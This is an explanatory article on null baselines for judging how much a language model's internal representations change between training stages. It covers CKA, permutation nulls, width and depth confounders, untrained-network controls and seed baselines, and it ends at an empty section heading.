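# Null baselines for judging how much a neural network's internals change between training stages

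## What a similarity score between two training stages measures

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Later stages train the same network further, for instance by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, or by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards answers that a checker or judge accepts. Every stage adjusts the network's weights, and some change its behaviour a great deal. Researchers also want to know how much a stage changes the network's internals. They tend to report a single number, either a similarity score between the model before and after the stage or the share of internal features that survive it. Judging whether that number is high or low requires a null baseline, which is a reference measurement to compare it with.

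A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights, saved at one moment of training, and a training stage turns one checkpoint into another. The base model is the checkpoint before the stage under study, and the post-trained model is the checkpoint after it, so these labels depend on which stage is being studied. In *PRISM*, for example, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave released models a "mid-training" phase of about 27 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and science, and then applied RL. The mid-trained checkpoint is the base model when RL is the stage under study.

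### From two checkpoints to two matrices

As a network processes a text, each layer outputs one number per neuron for every token. These numbers are called activations. To compare two checkpoints, a researcher runs the same texts through both and records the activations of the same layer each time. This produces two activation matrices. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sets out the convention that each matrix has one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row corresponds to the same text in both matrices.

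A text has many tokens but only one row in the matrix, so the activations of its tokens must be reduced to a single vector. Runwal and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of a text. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) kept only the special token whose final activation feeds the classifier. The choice of texts also affects the score. In the last layer of Granite-3.3, Runwal and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.63 between the original and the mid-trained checkpoint on mathematics prompts, and about 0.89 on Wikipedia text. A score therefore depends on the layer, the inputs and the way tokens are summarised, as well as on the pair of models.

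### Linear CKA

The commonest score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into the study of neural networks. Their idea was to compare relations between inputs instead of comparing neurons. Within each model one computes how alike the activations are for every pair of texts, and then one checks whether the two tables of likeness agree. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two activation matrices, after subtracting from each column its mean. With the plain dot product as the measure of likeness, the score is

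$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the same quantity as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Where a distance is handier, one takes 1 − CKA.

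An invented layer with two neurons and four texts is enough to see the formula at work. The columns already have mean zero.

| Text | Base, neuron 1 | Base, neuron 2 | Post-trained, neuron 1 | Post-trained, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Neuron 1 has not changed. Neuron 2 used to separate A and C from B and D, and now separates A and D from B and C, so its new values have no correlation with its old ones. The matrix $X^{\top}X$ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{16^2+4^2}=\sqrt{272}$, and $Y^{\top}Y$ has the same norm. The only nonzero entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is 16. CKA is therefore 256/272, or about 0.94, and the distance is only 0.06, even though half of the neurons in this layer no longer do anything like what they did.

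If we instead scramble neuron 1 in the same way and leave neuron 2 unchanged, the score drops to 16/272, about 0.06. Neuron 1's activation swings twice as widely as neuron 2's, so it has four times the variance. Variance enters the score once for each model, which gives neuron 1 sixteen times the weight. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting CKA as a sum over pairs of principal directions, with each pair weighted by the variance that its two directions explain. A training stage can therefore change many low-variance directions and still leave CKA close to 1.

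CKA stays at 1 if the only change is to swap the two neurons, rotate the whole cloud of activations, multiply every activation by a constant or, because of the centring, add one fixed vector to every activation. Kornblith and colleagues had good reasons to want a score unaffected by rotation, since the order of neurons is arbitrary and two networks with different starting weights have no common set of axes. But two stages of one model do have common axes, and later layers read from particular directions along them. In a case where this matters, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared directions for eight features in a base model with those in its instruction-tuned successor, while the successor processed text it had generated. The cosine between old and new directions was negative for all eight (−0.06 to −0.38), but CKA stayed at 0.79 or higher for six of them. A researcher with only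 the cosines would report that the representation had been replaced, though CKA alone would probably have led them to report that it had survived.

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one centred matrix as closely as possible onto the other. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested it as one of 24 measures.

### Counting features

CKA summarises a whole layer, but many researchers would rather know which particular features a stage keeps. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation, is a latent (many papers say "feature"). An encoder computes which latents are active on a given input and how strongly, and a decoder adds up their directions to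 rebuild the original activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for a small language model and 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

Latents come in no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing up their latents. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. One can pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, though several latents may then share a partner, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Paulo and Belrose prefer the Hungarian algorithm but report that the choice makes little difference. They count a latent as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors give it the same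 partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

Feature overlap is the share of latents that pass such a test. Suppose a dictionary has four latents, whose cosines with their partners are 0.96, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.31. The overlap is 75 percent at a threshold of 0.7 and 25 percent at 0.9. To study a training stage, researchers train one SAE on the base model and another on the post-trained model, then compute the overlap in the same way. Unlike CKA, the overlap falls when activations rotate. It is also below 100 percent when the model hasn't changed, because two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random initializations disagree about many of their latents.

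A crosscoder avoids the pairing step by training one dictionary on both models at once. For a given input, each latent has one activation, shared by both models, and two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activations and one for the post-trained model's. If one direction has almost no length and the other does not, researchers count the latent as specific to the model with the longer direction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the two lengths on a scale from 0 (base model only) to 1 (post-trained model only) and treat 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. Researchers now use such counts to support claims about whole training methods. For example, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) concludes from crosscoders that supervised fine-tuning replaces a good part of a model's features while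 RL mostly preserves them.

### One number, two readings

Suppose someone measures a CKA of 0.93 between a base model and its post-trained version. (The figure is invented, as are the next few.)

If unrelated models score 0.10 on the same layer and texts, the stage's drop of 0.07 is about 8 percent of the 0.90 drop that would leave the model with nothing in common with its starting point. If two runs of the same fine-tuning that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, also score 0.93 against each other, then the stage has moved the model no further than chance alone moves two such runs apart, and "almost nothing changed" is a fair summary.

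Suppose instead that unrelated models score 0.85, and that an equal amount of ordinary further pretraining leaves the base model at 0.995. The same score of 0.93 is then almost halfway from identical to unrelated, and its drop from 1 is fourteen times the drop from further pretraining. "Much changed" is also a fair description in this case. A score of 0.85 is plausible for models that have learned nothing in common, since *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, higher than the 0.612 between trained ones.

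In the PRISM experiments, CKA between the checkpoints before and after RL was above 0.998 in every model and on every type of text, and Runwal and colleagues conclude that RL preserves the geometry that mid-training created. Yet the same RL stage raised the share of held-out mathematics problems that LLaMA-3.1 solved from 43.1 to 64.6 percent. Similar activations can still produce different outputs, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out. But the 0.998 is hard to interpret. In Granite-3.3, RL moved the weights about 580 times less than mid-training did, and any update that small might leave CKA near 1, whatever it taught the model. The paper reports that resampling the 200 texts shifts its scores by at most 0.0001 (one standard deviation). This shows how little the choice of texts matters, but it doesn't show what a different update of the same size would have scored.

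A null baseline is the score that the same measurement gives in a reference case where the change of interest is absent by construction. "The same measurement" means the same layer, texts, token summary and threshold. Subtracting the change in the baseline from the change between the stages gives the excess change. In the second invented case, with further pretraining as the baseline, the excess change is 0.07 − 0.005 = 0.065. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues explain that some such reference is hard to avoid because there is no general ground truth for how similar two representations are. In several tests, they therefore build groups of models that differ in a known way and check only whether a measure gives higher scores within groups than between them.

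*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) uses "null" in another sense, to mean the pretrained model itself. It reports that CKA with this "null" model falls to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers during fine-tuning. Those scores measure change from the starting point, but they still need a baseline. The paper does provide a baseline for task performance. Its largest pretrained network, with its inner layers frozen, scores 44.7 on a test of who did what to whom, while an untrained network of the same design scores 26.1. The paper attributes the difference of 18.6 to pretraining.

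*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) ranks several post-trained variants of Llama-3-8B by their CKA with a common base. We can compare models this way without calling any one score high or low, but we still need to know how much the scores of two runs of the same variant would differ.

The two ends of the scale are also easy to mix up. The top is the best score attainable when one model is measured twice. For CKA this is 1, since the same checkpoint and the same texts give the same matrix. For feature overlap it is lower, because measuring twice means training a second SAE. If two SAEs on the base model alone overlap by 45 percent (invented again), then 43 percent between stages is about as good as it could be, though it would look like a heavy loss if the maximum were assumed to be 100. The bottom is the score of unrelated models, which need not be near 0. This end fits the definition of a null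 baseline a little awkwardly, because it lacks correspondence between the models rather than change. It is the right reference for a claim that something persisted, while a claim that something changed needs a reference nearer the top. Most of the useful ones near the top are models that went through some training other than the training in question. Phang and colleagues used such a reference in 2021, when they compared the similarity between fine-tuned and untuned models with the similarity between two fine-tuning runs with different random restarts.

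| Baseline | How one obtains it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated representations | Shuffle which input goes with which activation in one model (a permutation null), or compare models that share no training | Is the score higher than it would be if the two models had nothing in common? |
| Other seeds | Repeat the training with a different seed, from scratch or from the same checkpoint (forked runs) | Is the change larger than the scatter between equivalent runs? |
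| Matched continued pretraining | Train the base model on ordinary pretraining data for as long as the stage lasted | Is the change due to this stage in particular, or would any further training produce it? |
| Random-label fine-tuning | Fine-tune on the real inputs with labels assigned at random | Does the change depend on what the labels teach? |
| Repeated dictionary runs | Run the same SAE or crosscoder method again where the model has not changed | How many latents would seem lost or new although nothing happened to the model? |

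## The score that unrelated representations get by chance

Two unrelated sets of activations rarely score exactly 0. How far above 0 they score depends on the measure, the number of texts and the width of the layer (how many neurons it has), so each comparison needs its own estimate of the chance level. The simplest way to get one is to deliberately break the link between the two models and measure the score that remains.

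### Shuffling the texts

Each row of the base model's activation matrix comes from the same text as the corresponding row of the post-trained model's matrix. Shuffling the rows of one matrix breaks this pairing but preserves each neuron's variance and the correlations between neurons within each model. The scores from many such shuffles make up the permutation null.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a procedure that works for any similarity score:

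1. Compute the observed score $s$ with the texts correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix at random and compute the score again. Do this $K$ times; they recommend at least 200.
3. Sort the observed score and the $K$ shuffled scores into one list, from lowest to highest. At a significance level of 5 percent, the critical value $\tau$ is the score at position $0.95(K+1)$, rounded up. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201 scores.
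4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s$. The p-value, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a score this high, is $p=(1+\text{count})/(K+1)$.
5. Rescale the observed score to $s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$.

The calibrated score is 0 for any raw score at or below the critical value and 1 for a perfect match. Adding 1 to the count treats the true pairing as one more possible shuffle. This keeps the p-value above zero. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Gröger and colleagues prove that adding 1 also keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level, even when $K$ is small.

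The invented layer from the previous section, with four texts and two neurons, scored 0.94 although one of its neurons had changed completely. It is small enough to check every order of the texts by hand. There are 24 orders, and their average score is 0.49. Eight of them score 0.94 or more, so the p-value is 8/24, or one in three. (The 24 orders already include the true one, so there is no need to add 1.) With so few texts, a score of 0.94 is no evidence that the two models have anything in common.

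The method assumes that rows are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. This can fail if rows come in groups, such as tokens from the same document. When they do, Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling only within groups or moving whole groups together. Shuffling takes little compute because it only reorders the existing table of similarities between texts. On a single graphics card, 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

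### Why wide layers score high by chance

The numerator of CKA adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. Two unrelated neurons have a true covariance of 0, but in a sample of $n$ texts it comes out slightly above or below. Squaring makes all these small errors positive, so they can't cancel out. For independent neurons with variance 1, each squared covariance averages $1/(n-1)$. Two layers of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ have $d_x d_y$ pairs of neurons, so the expected total is

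$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where $C$ is the table of sample covariances. After CKA's normalisation, this leaves a chance level of order $d/n$, which Gröger and colleagues call the width confounder.

We can work out the level itself in a simple case. Suppose both layers have width $d$ and their activations are independent Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction. The squared norm of each layer's own covariance table then averages $d(n+d)/(n-1)$. Dividing $d^2/(n-1)$ by this gives an expected CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. For a width of 4,096, which is common in language models of around 8 billion parameters, the formula gives:

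| Number of texts | CKA of two unrelated noise matrices |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

These values are calculated from the formula, not measured in any paper. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a published approximation, $d/(n+d+1)$ when the widths are equal, that gives almost the same values.

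Real activations usually have a lower chance level, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Statisticians have known linear CKA since the 1970s as the RV coefficient, and its average over all possible shuffles has an exact formula. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give it as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{CKA})=\frac{\sqrt{\beta_x\beta_y}}{n-1},\qquad \beta=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

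where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of a matrix along its principal directions. The quantity $\beta$ is an effective dimension. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one line, and it equals the width if every direction has the same variance. In the noise example with 1,000 texts, the sample has a $\beta$ of about 800, and the formula again gives 0.80. If a real layer had a $\beta$ of 20 (an invented figure), the chance level with 1,000 texts would be only 0.02. The width alone therefore doesn't settle whether a study has a problem, but a researcher can compute $\beta$ from the activations in a line or two of code.

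This formula gives only the average, and the critical value lies above it. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) derives the same average by another route and explains why the chance scores tend to have a long upper tail. This skew makes it safer to take the critical value from the ranked shuffle scores than to add a few standard deviations to their mean. Gröger and colleagues found that standardising scores by the mean and standard deviation of the shuffles produced artefacts when the distribution was skewed.

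The width effect also shows up in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues ran two families of image models, whose members differ only in width, on the same 1,024 images. The critical value rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (correlation 0.88).

Debiased CKA is an alternative to shuffling that removes the chance level algebraically. Each model's similarity table includes every text's similarity to itself, on the diagonal. These entries are large in both tables whatever the models have learned, which inflates the score. Debiased CKA leaves them out and adjusts the centring to match. Unrelated representations then score about 0 on average, and individual scores can be slightly negative.

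Murphy and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased CKA on brain recordings and image networks. With ordinary CKA, shuffling which image went with which brain response lowered the score only slightly for fMRI scans and not at all for magnetic recordings. With debiased CKA, shuffled and random data scored zero, and only correctly paired fMRI scans kept a small positive score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) adopts debiased CKA for language models because adding noise or shuffling the correspondence raised the ordinary CKA score.

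Gröger and colleagues found that debiasing and shuffling agree closely for a single pair of layers, so the choice between them hardly matters there. Shuffling also works for scores with no known correction. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) describes a further bias that arises when researchers observe only a sample of the neurons, and offers an estimator that corrects for it. This bias mostly affects brain recordings, because researchers can record every neuron in a layer of an artificial network.

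### Searching over many layers

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be above their average. Gröger and colleagues call this the depth confounder. They show that for $M$ pairs, the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $\sigma$ describes the spread of the chance scores. The bound grows slowly with $M$, but deeper models can still look more alike simply because there are more pairs to search. In a test on pure noise, the maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

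Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't solve this. In the same test, the result still rose with depth. Each shuffle has to go through the whole analysis, which means shuffling the texts once, applying that order to every layer of one model, computing all the pairs, and recording the maximum. Repeating this $K$ times gives the chance distribution of the number the paper will report.

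Comparisons between training stages mostly match each layer with itself, which avoids searching for the best-matching layer. But a claim such as "RL changed layer 19 the most" still depends on picking the lowest of many scores. Some layer will always have the lowest score, even if the differences between layers are noise. Whichever baseline researchers use for such a claim, they have to pick the most changed layer from each baseline run in the same way.

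### A retest of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and another text. Some of the evidence came from raw similarity scores. More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, which can raise these scores by chance, so Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibrated scores.

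They used 1,024 image-text pairs, with language models from three families and vision models from five, which made 204 pairs of models. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all layers, as in the original work. They then measured how strongly the scores rose with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

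| Similarity score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (on a smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so its raw correlation of 0.65 is probably due in large part to the search over layers, which debiasing doesn't correct for. Linear CKA still has a correlation of 0.45 after calibration, so "much weakened" would be a fairer description than the paper's claim that the trend in CKA disappeared.

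The score in the last row compares nearest neighbours. For each input, it takes the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in each model (here $k=10$) and measures the fraction that the two lists share. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 in this experiment, regardless of width. The trend in this score survived almost unchanged. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

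The paper's most extreme case is a version of CKA that treats only very close inputs as alike. Its raw scores were near 1.0, which a researcher would have read as almost perfect agreement. After calibration, the scores fell to about zero, and for most pairs of models they were not significantly above chance.

### Untrained networks

A permutation null removes everything that two models share, including the inputs. But two networks that have learned nothing in common still process the same texts. If two texts are nearly identical, their activations will probably be similar in almost any network, trained or not. A score can therefore be far above the permutation null and still reflect only the texts. Untrained networks provide a second chance-level reference that can show how much of a score comes from the inputs and the architecture.

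In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image-recognition network. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the trained network and a fine-tuned version of it had a CKA of only 0.95. With so few images, the width confounder may well have contributed to both scores. But when Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each likeness table that the likeness of the raw images could predict, the random pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair scored 0.72.

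They then built a full null distribution from 50 random networks and compared it with 50 pairs of trained networks, each with one trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection and one on ImageNet. In the third of eight blocks of layers, none of the 50 pairs had a CKA score above chance when the random networks were made by adding noise, but all 50 did when those networks were made by shuffling the trained weights within each layer. Calling a baseline a "random network" is therefore not specific enough. From the fifth block on, no pair scored above chance with either method.

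Gröger and colleagues also compared unrelated random networks on shared inputs, and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This seems to contradict Cui and colleagues' result, but the difference is probably due to the inputs. Gröger and colleagues used Gaussian noise, in which all pairs of inputs are about equally similar, whereas some pairs of photographs or texts are much more alike than others. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports high CKA between untrained language models, which is consistent with Cui and colleagues' result.

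The trained models in that study scored lower than the untrained ones, so the similarity between two untrained networks can't always serve as a floor. This is possibly because random layers preserve the geometry of the inputs fairly well, while training changes it differently in each model. To judge whether something persisted through a training stage, it probably makes more sense to use the similarity between the base model and an untrained copy of itself as the baseline, because the base model is then on one side of both comparisons.

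*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the broadest case for untrained controls. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper argues that many methods for interpreting neural networks, including sparse autoencoders, similarly return plausible results for networks with random weights. It proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised versions, then computing the p-value with the formula above, replacing $K$ with $B$. Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05.

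In one of its experiments, simple classifiers learned to tell positive from negative film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies with random weights. Another experiment used a small language model's activations for place names to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer already explained about 45 percent of the variation. After these vectors had passed through layers with random weights, the resulting activations still explained about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

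The paper lists several ways to build such a control and stresses that each answers a different question. They don't all suit a similarity score between training stages:

- **Random weights throughout the network.** This gives the score that comes from the architecture and the inputs.
- **Random weights in one block only.** The rest of the network stays trained, so the control isolates what that block has learned.
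- **A random rotation of the activations.** CKA ignores rotation, so the score between a layer and its rotated copy is exactly 1, and the control is useless. For a comparison of feature directions it works well, because a rotation destroys any match between them.
- **A partly trained checkpoint.** This tests whether a result needs the full training run or was already there earlier.
- **Shuffled labels.** These suit classifiers trained on activations. CKA between two checkpoints uses no labels.

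Feature overlap needs its own chance level, because shuffling texts has no effect on a comparison of learned directions. This chance level is practically zero for random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 131,000 random ones has a cosine similarity of about 0.07 (a rough estimate), far below the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose use.

### Two stages of one model are never unrelated

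These references are poorly suited to studying training stages because a post-trained model starts as an exact copy of the base model, so CKA between the two is 1 before the first update. The score would fall to the level of shuffled texts only if a stage destroyed nearly everything the model had learned. Rejecting independence is therefore almost guaranteed, and it does not show how much the stage changed the model.

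Models pass this test easily. In the retest of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the vision and language models shared no weights and processed different kinds of input, yet all 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. Two stages of one model will almost always reach this minimum too, whether training changed the model a little or a lot. A paper that reports "significant similarity (p < 0.01)" between a base model and its RL-trained version has therefore confirmed only that one came from the other.

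The calibrated score is more useful than the p-value, because it still varies once significance is certain. It also matters whenever widths, layers or sample sizes differ between the comparisons. Rearranging its definition gives

$$1-s_{\text{cal}}=\frac{1-s}{1-\tau}$$

for any score above the critical value. Calibration thus magnifies the measured change by a factor of $1/(1-\tau)$. At a critical value of 0.04 this hardly matters, but at 0.80 the change becomes five times as large.

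The correction is needed because the width confounder also affects representations that are truly similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a model in which two layers share part of a Gaussian signal. If the number of inputs $n$ stays fixed and the width $d$ keeps growing, CKA approaches 1 however weak the shared signal is. At finite widths, it follows from their model that the measured change (1 − CKA) is roughly the true change times $n/(n+d)$. Two stages with a width of 4,096 and a true CKA of 0.90 would score about 0.98 on 1,000 texts and 0.90 on 100,000. Two research groups using these sample sizes on the same pair of checkpoints would therefore report changes that differ by a factor of about five.

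Comparisons between model sizes have the same problem. Suppose RL changes a model of width 2,048 and a model of width 8,192 equally, and a researcher measures both on 1,000 texts. In this idealised case, CKA would drop about three times less in the wider model, and the researcher might conclude that large models are more resistant to RL. The effect is weaker in real layers to the extent that their effective dimension is lower than their width. But effective dimension can vary between layers, so differences in CKA across the layers of a single model can reflect differences in the chance level as well as in how much each layer changed.

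When a researcher compares a stage with a baseline for the same model, layer and texts, the distortion affects both measurements in largely the same way. The ratio between the two changes therefore stays about right. But both changes shrink, and so does the difference between them (the excess change), so its size can't be compared between studies without calibration or debiasing.

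## Variation between training runs that differ only in their seed

A second run of the same training with a new seed is a much closer reference than shuffled texts or untrained networks, which are too unlike a real training stage to show whether its effect was small. The seed determines incidental choices, mainly the starting values of new weights and the order of the data, so any difference between the two runs is unintended. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2020 finding by Dodge and colleagues that these two choices contribute equally to the variation in performance between fine-tuning runs.

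"Seed baseline" can mean two different things, depending on when the runs part ways.

| | Independent seeds | Forked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the runs part | Before pretraining | At the base model, just before the stage under study |
| What they share | Architecture, training data and recipe | All of these, plus the base model's weights |
| What differs | Starting weights and data order for the whole of pretraining | Data order, any newly added weights and, in RL, the answers that the model happens to sample |
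| Question answered | How different can two models be that learned from the same data? | How much of the stage's change would come out differently if one ran the stage again? |

Whether runs are forked from one base model or pretrained independently also limits the usable scores. Forked runs inherit the base model's axes, so a researcher can compare them by CKA or by the cosines between feature directions. Independently pretrained models don't share axes, so those cosines would be near chance even if both models worked the same way.

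### The distance between seeds as a threshold

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used independent seeds to test similarity measures. They wanted measures that respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to other changes. They mainly tested linear CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, which finds the directions in two layers whose activations correlate most strongly and takes a weighted average of those correlations.

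One of their experiments damages a layer step by step:

1. Record the last-layer activations of a pretrained BERT model with 768 neurons per layer.
2. Delete principal components of these activations, starting with those that have the least variance.
3. After each deletion, measure the distance between the reduced and the original activations. Also train a simple classifier on the reduced activations to tell positive from negative film reviews.
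4. Find the point where the distance exceeds the average distance between BERT models pretrained from different seeds. Ding and colleagues count the damage as detectable only from this point on.

With all components in place, the classifier was right 80 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
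|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

One can delete all but about 23 of the layer's 768 components before its CKA distance from the original layer matches that of a model trained with another seed. By then, the classifier has lost more than half of its accuracy above chance.

The reason is CKA's heavy weighting of high-variance directions, and in this case we can calculate the effect. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$ and only the $k$ largest components remain, the score between the original and the reduced layer is

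$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

In an invented example, a layer has 768 components with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Keeping only the first 23 removes 48 percent of the variance, but CKA between the original and reduced activations is still 0.987. Procrustes distance is more sensitive to the removal because it depends on the variances themselves, while CKA depends on their squares. Ding and colleagues first scale both sets of activations to the same overall size, so the distance ranges from 0 to 2. Here it equals $2-2\sqrt{0.52}$, or about 0.56.

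PWCCA reacts soonest to the deletions, but it also reacts strongly to the seed. When Ding and colleagues compared all layers of BERT models from different seeds, PWCCA rated layer 7 of one model as further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA rated layer 7 of the other model as closer to layer 7 than layers 4 and 10 of the same model were. CKA probably reacts less to both the seed and the deletions for the same reason. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization adds noise mostly to unimportant components, and CKA gives those almost no weight.

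The accuracy figures show that a change smaller than the distance between seeds can remove a good deal of usable information. They come from one layer, one task and a newly trained classifier, so they don't show how BERT itself would behave without the components.

### How far apart independently trained models are

The distance between seeds depends on the layer. Ren and colleagues studied the 25 models of the MultiBERTs collection, which repeat BERT's pretraining with different seeds. For each pair of models and each layer, they trained an invertible neural network to map one model's activations onto the other's, then measured the mismatch that remained. It was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, and in layers 7 to 12 it rose from 0.03 to more than 0.06. One threshold averaged over all layers would therefore make changes in early layers look too small and changes in late layers too large. (The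 mismatch is a plain Euclidean distance, so part of the rise could simply reflect larger activations in the deeper layers.)

After fine-tuning, the largest mismatch in the deep layers doubled to about 0.12, while the early layers hardly changed. The models already differed before fine-tuning, so we can't infer from the doubling how much they would have varied if fine-tuning had started from the same model each time.

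*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares a change of seed with changes in the training data for image models. For each class of image, the method splits the activations of one model's layer into ten "concepts", which are directions that respond to recurring visual patterns. It then uses the other model's activations to predict the strength of each concept. The concept similarity is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

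Two small networks trained from scratch on photographs of birds with different seeds learned highly similar concepts. Another network was trained without all 169 classes of waterbirds, and then only its final classifier was retrained on the full set. Its accuracy was 25 percent, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary network, but there were only slightly more dissimilar concepts between these two networks than between the two seeds. Adding photographs of cars to the training data made a much larger difference, and pretraining on the ImageNet collection made the largest. The baseline is rough because it uses only one pair of seeds, but the waterbird result agrees with the deletion experiment in that a clear loss of ability barely stood out from the difference between seeds.

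Another kind of seed check compares layers only within each model, though it can be mistaken for a comparison between models. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained small language models on formal logic before ordinary text. Their main results used a single run per condition, so they repeated the first 10 billion tokens of text training with three seeds. Within each run, they computed CKA between every pair of the model's 14 layers, giving a table of 91 scores. The tables from different seeds had an average correlation above 0.99, and corresponding scores differed by 0.014 to 0.020 on average.

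This shows that the pattern of similarity between layers is stable across seeds, but not that the activations are. Two models can have identical tables even if their activations are unrelated. For example, suppose we shuffle one model's texts, using the same new order at every layer. Its table stays the same, because each row of activations still lines up with the same text in the other layers. But its CKA with a second model, whose texts are in the original order, falls to the chance level.

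Cheng and colleagues found that, in layers 4 to 9, the model trained first on logic had a lower CKA with an ordinary model than models trained first on other symbolic data did. They conclude that logic produces a distinct and lasting organisation. To rule out chance, one would want to know the CKA between two ordinary models with different seeds and how much the scores vary when each condition is repeated, but the seed check doesn't measure either.

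### "Closer than two seeds, therefore little changed"

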